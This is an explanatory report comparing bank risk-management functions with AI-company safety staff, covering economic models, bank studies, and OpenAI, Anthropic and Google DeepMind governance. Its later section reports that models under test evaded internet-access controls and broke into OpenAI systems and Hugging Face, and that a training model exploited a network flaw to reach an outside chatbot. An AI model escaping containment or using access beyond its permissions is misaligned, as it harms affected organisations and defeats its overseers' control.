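If every firm checks, the opportunity lasts about 9.9 minutes. Half the firms find it and finish checking in time, and four-fifths of those trade. If no firm checks, it lasts only about 5.1 minutes, because firms trade sooner and accept trades they should refuse. Bouvard and Lee's equations then give each firm these expected profits:

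| | This firm checks | This firm skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| All other firms check | $0.80 million | $0.63 million |
| No other firm checks | $0.30 million | $0.40 million |

Each firm does best by copying the others. Each would earn twice as much if all of them checked as it would if none did. But once no firm checks, a firm that restores its check loses money because it usually arrives too late.

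If a boom then adds $1 million to the value of every trade, a firm whose competitors all check would earn $1.2 million by checking and about $1.26 million by skipping the check, so firms stop checking. Each ends up with $0.8 million, the same amount it earned when everyone checked before the boom.

Faster checks help only if they speed up more than trading does, because their effect depends on how long a check takes relative to the search. An earlier version of the paper (Bouvard and Lee 2016) cites a survey in which a quarter of banks needed three months or more to complete a group-wide stress test. It also mentions MF Global, a futures broker that had removed trading limits to speed up trades and lost $141.5 million through a rogue trader in February 2008.

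The 2016 version adds traders who can evade the check. Firms have to pay traders bonuses to make them search, but the bonuses also tempt them to skip the check, especially when competitors may take the trade first. Firms can take back the pay of traders they catch skipping it, but detection is uncertain. Competition can then erode checks even if a check takes no time.

Capital requirements would not stop firms from skipping the check, because skipping it already maximizes each firm's own value. A tax on trades would discourage good ones as well as bad. Bouvard and Lee favor mandatory risk management standards, which would stop any firm from gaining an advantage by dropping its check. Richard Williams, the former FDA official who joined a drug company, wanted strict enforcement for much the same reason. The argument could extend to AI companies racing to release models, if being first matters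 as much to them.

The result is weaker in some conditions. Customers may benefit when firms trade quickly, in ways that the firms' profits do not fully reflect. And if survivors take over a failed firm's business, caution is more profitable when competitors are reckless, because more of them will fail. The downward spiral is strongest when failures destroy value that no one else can capture.

### The assumptions that matter most

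Landier and colleagues assume that the risk manager's refusal is final. The chief risk officer at Wells Fargo could only persuade, and changing his pay would not have given him a veto. The model also assumes that the trader knows how the risk manager will react, since the trader changes her proposal only because she expects a refusal.

These models also cover one trader at a time, while a bank cares about its total risk. In *Banker Compensation and Bank Risk Taking* (Jarque and Prescott, 2013), performance pay does not affect a bank's risk if its employees' results are unrelated, presumably because gains and losses even out across many people. The danger comes from employees who win or lose together, as lenders to the same industry might. A risk manager who approves trades one by one could miss that link.

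None of these people can go to prison or pay a fine, but the trading example can include personal liability. When the precision is 0.6, the trader prefers the riskier asset. If the risk manager must pay $20,000 whenever a trade he approved fails, the trader switches to the safer asset. But the risk manager also becomes more cautious about good trades, approving 44 percent of them instead of 60 percent. A penalty can therefore strengthen a check and still cost the bank more in lost business than it saves.

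Independence may also reduce effort. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar study a manager who chooses projects and an employee who carries them out. If the two prefer different projects, the manager has more reason to choose on the evidence, but the employee puts less effort into projects he dislikes. Their trading model leaves out this loss of effort because the risk manager only approves or refuses trades.

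The trading model also covers only one decision, so the risk manager has no reputation to protect. Aghion and Tirole sketch how repeated dealings could change this. A patient superior who meets many subordinates can become known for overruling them only when a project would do real harm, so they stay willing to bring her new ideas. A risk manager who deals with the same traders for years has a similar reason to refuse a dangerous trade, even when his pay favors approving it, because the next trader will have heard what he did.

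## Statistical studies of whether stronger risk functions reduce harm

Models identify the conditions under which an independent check should work, but not how often real firms meet them. To find out, researchers have compared large groups of banks, including those that stayed out of trouble and never attracted an inquiry. Listed US banks suit this work because they publish details of their executives, directors and finances every year, and their share prices show daily how investors judge them.

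The main results conflict. In some studies, banks with stronger risk functions had smaller losses. But a law that forced banks to create risk posts had no clear effect, and banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of some risky products.

### An index of the risk function's strength

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They used company filings from 1994 to 2009 to score each bank every year on six features of its risk function.

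Four of the features concern the CRO: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with experience in banking or finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. A statistical technique combines the six into a single score, the risk management index, and gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together.

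Many banks scored poorly on individual features. In 69 percent of the yearly records, no independent director on the committee had financial experience. The CRO was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the records. But the share of banks with a CRO rose from 40 percent in 1994 to 100 percent by 2008.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured harm by tail risk, which they define as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. The measure suits a department whose main job is to prevent very large losses, but it can miss harm to customers, who bore much of the harm at Wells Fargo.

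Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. Ellul and Yerramilli report that a score one standard deviation higher went with 5.4 percent lower tail risk when they compared different banks, and 13.2 percent lower when they compared each bank only with itself in other years. The average fall on a bad day would then be 4.4 or 4.1 percent instead of 4.7, a modest improvement.

Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6 percent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the sizes of these crisis effects because this comparison could not remove unobserved differences between banks.

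It is also unclear how the high-scoring banks avoided losses. They seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the largest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

In normal years, banks with higher scores did not have higher share returns, so a CRO who asks for more staff during a boom can't expect to justify the request by pointing to the share price. Banks with higher scores did earn somewhat higher profits on their assets.

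### Whether cautious banks explain the result

A cautious board may explain both the powerful CRO and the low risk. The comparison could also understate the CRO's effect, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to build a strong risk department.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused heavy losses at many banks, to test whether banks choose their controls to match their risks. If so, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened their risk functions most. They did not, and their scores stayed lower than other banks' in the years that followed. This suggests that banks have lasting habits that affect both how much risk they take and how well they control it.

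Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of its lasting habits, but not of other changes that happen when its risk function gets stronger. Suppose a new chief executive sells a bank's riskiest loans and promotes its CRO in the same year. The bank's score would rise and its tail risk would fall, even if the CRO did nothing to reduce that risk.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They predicted each bank's later score from the average improvement among other banks of similar size. Those other banks presumably did not act because of the bank's private plans, so the predicted score should not reflect those plans. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

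This helps, but banks of similar size may also have entered the same new businesses, especially after a 1999 law loosened limits on what banks could do. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. They think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

The study also examined which parts of the index mattered. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid CRO, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. But in comparisons of each bank with itself over the longer period, neither the CRO's relative pay nor the committee's quality was significantly linked to tail risk on its own. The study therefore provides little evidence that a bank can reduce its risk just by paying its CRO more.

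Ellul and Yerramilli cite related evidence from mortgage lenders. At lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay, borrowers defaulted less often. Defaults are closer than a fall in the share price to the harm a lender's risk department tries to prevent. However, caution may explain both results, since cautious lenders may also choose to pay their risk managers well.

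### Whom the CRO reported to in the crisis

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected details of how 372 US banks were run in 2006. They then measured the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average return was minus 38 percent.

Having the chief risk officer (CRO) among the top executives made no visible difference. The 47 banks whose CRO was a top executive lost 38.5 percent on average, and the others lost 37.9 percent. Adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics did not change this.

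The result for reporting lines was much more striking, but only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, had the necessary data. Compared with otherwise similar banks, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants growth may give too little weight to a CRO's warnings.

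Only seven banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, their average would have fallen by ten points. The other 72 banks were the comparison group, which included banks with no CRO and banks whose CRO reported to someone else or had no stated reporting line.

That comparison group is a problem for the explanation. If access to the top matters, a CRO who reports to the chief executive should do at least as well as one who reports to someone more junior. But the six banks whose CROs reported to the chief executive did worse than the comparison group, so they may have had some other weakness. Aebi and colleagues found no valid way to rule out such hidden differences. They did check whether the result merely reflected the banks' old habits by adjusting for each bank's losses in 1998. The two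 reporting lines still had similar effects among the 75 banks that existed then.

In the main estimate for the 85 banks, having a board risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in a year with returns 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank's returns to match those of similar banks without one. The average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings may be a sign that directors took the work seriously, in which case requiring more meetings might achieve little.

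Aebi and colleagues point out that a CRO who restrains a bank during a boom may leave its shareholders with lower returns than those of less careful competitors, even if that CRO does well in a crisis. Their study covers only the crisis, so it doesn't measure any returns the banks gave up in the good years.

### Banks that the law forced to act

The Dodd-Frank Act and the rules under it allowed a better test, because they forced some banks to add a risk committee or CRO they had not chosen. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. The law required a committee at publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and regulators required a CRO at those with at least $50 billion.

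The main comparison used 52 banks that were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed in 2010 and when regulators checked bank sizes in 2014. In 2010, 38 of them already had a risk committee and 14 did not. Both groups faced the rest of the new law, so its other effects should have been similar. If requiring a committee reduces risk, risk should have fallen more at the 14 banks that had lacked one.

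The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price varied from day to day, again in standard deviations. This fell from 2.9 to 1.6 percent among banks that already had a committee, and from 2.6 to 1.7 percent among the fourteen that the law forced to act. The drop was 0.4 percentage points smaller at the fourteen, though a gap this small could be due to chance. Adjusting for other differences between the banks reduced the gap to about 0.1 points.

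The same comparison for CROs included only four banks that needed to add one and 19 that already had one. Risk at the four was higher afterward than the comparison predicted, by 23 percent of the typical bank's level. But the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterward.

In a second test, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks above and below the asset threshold at which the law requires a committee. A bank with $11 billion in assets should resemble one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one must have a committee. Among banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion, they found no significant difference in risk between the two groups. They could not repeat the test for CROs because only three suitable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

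The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of their tests, using several measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the versions, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in 83 percent. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The versions share the same banks, so they aren't 120 separate pieces of evidence.

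With only fourteen banks, the study could easily miss a modest benefit. In the 2019 version, requiring a committee appeared to increase the average loss on a bank's worst days by 0.4 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8 points. The true effect could therefore be a reduction of as much as 0.4 points, or 8 percent of the average loss, which is within the range that Ellul and Yerramilli found for a stronger risk function. The estimated chance that a bank would default, another of the study's measures, did fall at banks that had to add a committee, but only in some versions of the test.

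The law therefore did not produce a large reduction in risk through these two requirements, though it may have produced a small one.

### CROs who favored more risk

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Many commercial banks responded by appointing chief risk officers (CROs), according to *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin. Over the same period, banks bought far more of certain new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a loan or bond.

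*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that chief risk officers (CROs) encouraged risk-taking by banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe its finding as evidence that hiring a CRO led banks to take more risk between 1995 and 2010, judged by their use of derivatives. The study covers the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by Ncontracts, which sells risk management software.

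One explanation is that the CROs had their own agenda. Many risk experts wanted to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns relative to the risk it takes. For example, if a trading desk may risk losing up to $100 million but normally risks only $60 million, a traditional risk manager might see the other $40 million as a useful cushion. A CRO trying to maximize risk-adjusted returns would see it as profit the bank was giving up, and might recommend derivatives to move closer to the limit. Pernell explains in an American Sociological Association press release that, by this reasoning, the margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

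This agenda also made CROs more welcome, because traders prefer someone who helps them earn more to someone who tells them to stop. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, suggests that risk experts wanted a role in raising the bank's share price. Some CROs may therefore have gained influence by giving up the goal of reducing risk. In studies that measure only influence, this would appear as a success.

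The other explanation draws on moral licensing, the idea from psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward. Pernell and colleagues extend this idea to organizations. Once a bank appoints a CRO, its trading desk managers may police themselves less. Pernell told the University of Toronto that other managers may have taken the new post as a sign that someone else was already handling risk.

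Consultants made the same complaint about drug quality units, and critics of the three lines of defense made it about banks. Pernell and colleagues add evidence from many firms that is consistent with the complaint. But under either explanation a bank would hold more derivatives, so the increase alone cannot show which is correct, or whether both are.

A bank may also have appointed a CRO before expanding its derivatives business because it was planning that expansion, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions. Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a bank can use them to protect itself against losses as well as to bet.

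### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed an influential account of symbolic compliance by studying how US employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which courts and officials could easily see. Some of these offices changed how companies hired and promoted people, while others let managers carry on as before. Judges gradually accepted the offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers' idea of compliance influenced what the law required of them.

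Banks could respond to a risk committee rule in the same way. Dodd-Frank's rules require a separate committee that has an independent chair, meets at least quarterly and consists of members who understand risk management, including at least one expert. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check the first three requirements in public filings, but could not objectively judge whether the members understood risk. A bank complying only on paper could therefore meet every requirement that outsiders can easily check. The researchers suggest that banks may have created committees and appointed CROs without giving them any power, but are unsure how likely this is when regulators supervise banks so closely.

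Banks also wrote more about risk, with the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's filings rising from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The increase was no greater at banks that had to add a committee or CRO. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, concludes that these two requirements did not by themselves improve attention to risk management. Word counts are a crude measure, because a bank can write more about risk without changing its lending.

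Even when financial institutions chose to form risk committees between 1994 and 2008, the effect was largely symbolic, according to research cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues. But when researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees for more than an hour each, the chairs described asking management hard questions and building close relationships with senior risk staff. They also complained that regulatory paperwork took up much of their committees' time. The chairs had an obvious reason to present their committees well, but their complaint suggests that even a committee that takes its job seriously can have little time to do it.

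Purely symbolic compliance and moral licensing predict different results. If a bank appoints a CRO only for show and everyone there knows it, traders have no reason to change their behavior, and risk should stay the same. If traders believe the CRO is handling risk, they may become more careless, and risk should rise. An ineffective risk function that traders trust could therefore do more harm than one that nobody takes seriously.

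### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions about different periods, as the table shows.

| Study | Banks and years | What it tested | Measure of harm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | CRO's rank and pay, and board oversight | Share losses on the worst days | 5 to 13 percent lower with a higher score |
| Aebi and colleagues | 85 banks, 2007–08 | CRO's reporting line | Share returns in the crisis | 24 points higher if the CRO reported to the board |
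| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–15 | Committee or CRO required by law | Daily changes in share price | No reliable effect |
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Appointment of a CRO | Holdings of new derivatives | Higher after an appointment |

The studies disagree partly because having a CRO is different from giving the CRO power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues and Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a CRO. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, so the differences in the banks' scores came from rank, pay and the board committee. High rank and an active committee could therefore make a difference even if the title alone did not. This distinction doesn't explain why Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from a CRO's seat among the top executives.

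The researchers also defined the post differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer with bank-wide duties as a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title. Some banks that had to appoint a CRO may therefore already have had someone doing much of the job, in which case the new title would have changed little.

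Voluntary adoption differs from forced adoption partly because of which banks choose to create a risk committee. Before Dodd-Frank, the banks that had one tended to be larger and more complex, and to have less capital to absorb losses. A simple lender with plenty of capital could monitor its bad loans through its audit committee, so it had less need for a risk committee. Many of the banks that the law forced to create one may therefore have had the least to gain. Their results cannot show what would happen if the law imposed a strong risk function on a reckless bank.

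Data on US banks from 2003 to 2018 support this distinction. Banks that had to set up a risk committee showed no reduction in risk afterward. Those that chose to set one up had lower tail risk, but their share prices varied more from day to day. Banks whose voluntary committees had more members with risk expertise had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. But banks that choose expert directors may be better run in other ways, so expertise may not explain these results. The law had helped to solve this problem by taking away some banks' choice about whether to have a committee.

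Lower tail risk combined with larger daily changes could also reconcile some of the findings. A bank with good controls might take more ordinary risk while avoiding the few bets that could ruin it. Kaplan and Mikes similarly argued that risk management lets firms take on riskier projects. If so, a bank's derivatives holdings could rise while its worst losses shrank. Pernell and colleagues have reason to doubt this explanation for the years before the crisis, because the new derivatives were untested and banks could not be sure how they would behave in a crash.

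The results also depend on the period studied. Before the crisis, a chief risk officer could be one of the few people restraining a bank. After 2010, regulators also imposed stress tests and stricter capital requirements, so a new risk committee had less to add. Risk fell sharply after the crisis even at banks that already had a committee.

Together, these studies give lawmakers little reason to expect much from a rule that only creates a CRO post. The evidence is better, but still uncertain, for giving a CRO high rank and the backing of directors who know the business and meet often. None of the four studies tests a law that gives a risk function the right to refuse a deal, so they are not evidence for or against the drug industry's approach.

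### Later bank research and other industries

*Risk governance*, a later study, looks at what boards do rather than which posts they create. It examines the standards that US bank holding companies adopted after regulators intervened. These include risk appetite practices, by which a board decides how much risk the bank should take. Banks that adopted these practices performed significantly better. This fits the idea that directors' decisions matter more than the existence of a committee, but well-run banks may have been quicker to adopt the practices.

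Evidence about banks does not transfer easily to quality units or security departments. None of these studies tests whether drug makers with more quality staff sell fewer defective drugs, or whether companies with a higher-ranking CISO suffer fewer breaches. Simple comparisons between companies could easily get the direction of either effect wrong.

Suppose two drug plants each make 20 defective batches a year. The first has a large quality unit that finds 15 of them, and the second has a small one that finds five. The first plant's records show three times as many defects, although it ships only five bad batches and the second ships 15. A researcher would need a measure that does not depend on the quality unit's own work, such as tests by an outside laboratory on drugs bought from pharmacies.

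Studies of security have the same difficulty, because a better-equipped department discovers break-ins that a weaker one would miss. Companies also tend to raise the CISO's rank after a disaster, as Equifax did, so comparing current rank with past breaches would make high-ranking CISOs look ineffective. A useful study would record the CISO's rank first and then count later breaches that outsiders could detect, such as stolen data for sale online. Even then, companies that expect more attacks might give the CISO a higher rank from the start.

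## The standing of safety staff inside AI companies

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few for the statistical comparisons researchers have made among banks. Evidence about their safety staff comes instead from the companies' own policies, employees who resign or talk to reporters, outside reviewers and a few serious incidents. Under OpenAI's policies, safety staff advise the executives, who make the decisions. Anthropic has given formal power to a named officer, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given it to a review forum, but neither the officer nor the forum is necessarily independent of the people who build the models.

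### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company checks its most capable models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Before a release, staff test the model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

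The group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and funds the safety work, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat within a year. The US guidelines for large banks reduce this danger by having directors approve the hiring, removal and pay of the chief risk executive.

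The group has the final say on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. That makes it harder for a product team to avoid scrutiny by reclassifying a problem, as managers at Wittman did.

OpenAI's rules on records are stronger. The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Security departments use similar risk acceptances, but theirs expire on a set date, while OpenAI's approach relies on someone noticing that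 conditions have changed. The framework makes two OpenAI companies and the board of the Irish one responsible for following the rules, but not a named executive, as the UK's regime for bank managers does.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because a new model, Astra, had come close to the framework's highest danger level for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

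The review before internal use addresses harm that a model could do before release, which a veto over release alone would not prevent. A rejected batch of cough syrup does no harm in a warehouse, but once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, but neither arrangement gives safety staff a veto.

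Safety staff have more power over what the public learns. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives the group some leverage over executives who would prefer to avoid an embarrassing incident.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes requiring staff to write structured safety documents before any further large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be safety cases, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Such a rule would let an overloaded reviewer turn down any run submitted without evidence of its safety, provided nobody overruled her.

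### Anthropic's officer and Google's forum

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. The officer had a share in the decision, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His rank makes him hard to ignore, but he also helps lead the research that produces the models he has to judge.

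Anthropic is unusually public about its reasoning and publishes long risk reports that argue for an estimate of the danger from its models. It released the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with one review by two of its own researchers and another by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. An employee who signs a public review has a reputation to protect, which makes it harder for a manager to soften the conclusions.

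The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in it and help choose its directors. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 report. He thought it should next time. The reason it did not ask is unclear, since the trustees may have been satisfied with the report or reluctant to challenge the company.

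According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. The forum can therefore veto a release, but safety staff control that veto only if they have enough votes or influence there. In February 2025, Google DeepMind committed to releasing a model with dangerous capabilities to the general public only after a corporate governance body had approved the model's safety case (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, it extended these reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

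Alongside the launch reviews, Google has a separate council of its senior managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. The council gives directors a way to hear about dangers, but it is unclear from this whether safety staff can speak to them without their own managers in the room. The newest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticizes Google for relying on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

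### Computing power as a budget

Safety researchers need computing power as well as salaries, because they have to run large models to test them. They compete for it with colleagues who want to train the next model or serve paying customers.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. *Fortune* reported that month, citing anonymous sources, that executives had repeatedly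 turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never got close to 20 percent.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the safety team could have ended up with a small share of the company's computing power, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, reserves 20 for safety research and doubles its capacity every year. After three years it has 800 units, and the safety team's 20 are 2.5 percent of the total. TD Bank's compliance staff were in a similar position, because their budget stayed flat while the bank grew. A fixed share of each year's capacity would have protected the team better, as would a right to complain to the board when executives refused a request.

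OpenAI's new monitoring of its models for dangerous behavior adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is better evidence of commitment than a promise, since the company gives up that computing capacity every day. But executives made the decision and could reverse it. The capacity is also used to monitor models, whereas Leike's team wanted the power to choose its own research.

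Researchers had described similar problems among an earlier group of employees who worked on fairness and other ethical questions in AI products. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed such staff and found that companies often acted only under outside pressure. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. The companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics work was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

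These interviewees faced the same difficulties as bank compliance officers, but their experience may not fully apply to today's safety staff. A model that breaks out of its test environment can threaten to stop a company's research, which a biased product rarely does. The interviews also give only the staff's account, and a product manager might have described the same disputes quite differently.

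The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. It told the news site The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle separate dangers. This may put experts closer to the work, but it also makes it easier for each of them to miss a danger that spans more than one team's area.

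### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it.

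On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. In a smaller incident on September 20, a model in training used a flaw in a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused a second time, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

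OpenAI can now point to two occasions when safety concerns stopped valuable work, the kind of example that US prosecutors look for in a compliance program. Leaving expensive chips idle during a race with competitors costs far more than writing a policy. But both pauses followed incidents, one of them a public embarrassment, and it is unclear from public accounts whether safety staff insisted on stopping or executives wanted to stop anyway. Safety staff would show more authority by stopping a promising training run before anything had gone wrong.

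In the September incident, monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if researchers have not built a stop button into their own programs, and it halts the models if the system itself fails. But a faster switch would save little time if most of the delay in September went into deciding what to do. An engineer on duty at night needs to know that she may stop an expensive job on her own judgment and that nobody will punish her if the alarm is false.

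On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its Astra model at its highest danger level for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. The company's rules then required stronger protections before release, so evidence from safety tests changed how it handled a valuable product. Executives could accept the finding without giving up the revenue because the classification did not require them to abandon the release.

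### Resignations, leaks and company replies

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

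People give something up when they resign in public, so a public resignation is good evidence that they are sincerely worried. It is weaker evidence about how the company makes decisions, because a sincere person may know only part of what happened. Robinson's departure deserves particular attention because someone who writes a company's safety reports is well placed to compare them with what staff say in private. But one word about culture does not show that executives ignored a specific warning. Resignations also do not show how often safety staff won an argument, since people who get their way have less reason to leave.

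Many of those who stayed are worried too. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These people said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees believed researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

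With two dozen sources, the story is unlikely to be one disgruntled employee's invention. But the sources chose to talk to a reporter, so they may be more worried than their colleagues, and readers cannot tell how many of them work on safety. The article is also mostly about what employees fear executives will do. It describes the strongest models as still unreleased, which could mean that safety staff have real influence or that the models are not ready to sell.

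OpenAI responded to Axios by pointing to new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

Companies have an interest in reassuring regulators and investors, who in Anthropic's case now include public shareholders. A promise that a company "may" slow down commits it to very little. Dated claims about events, such as a pause from September 20 to October 1, are more useful because employees, reporters and courts can contradict them. Admissions that hurt a company are even more credible. For example, OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, and few companies would invent that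 to impress customers.

### Outside reviewers

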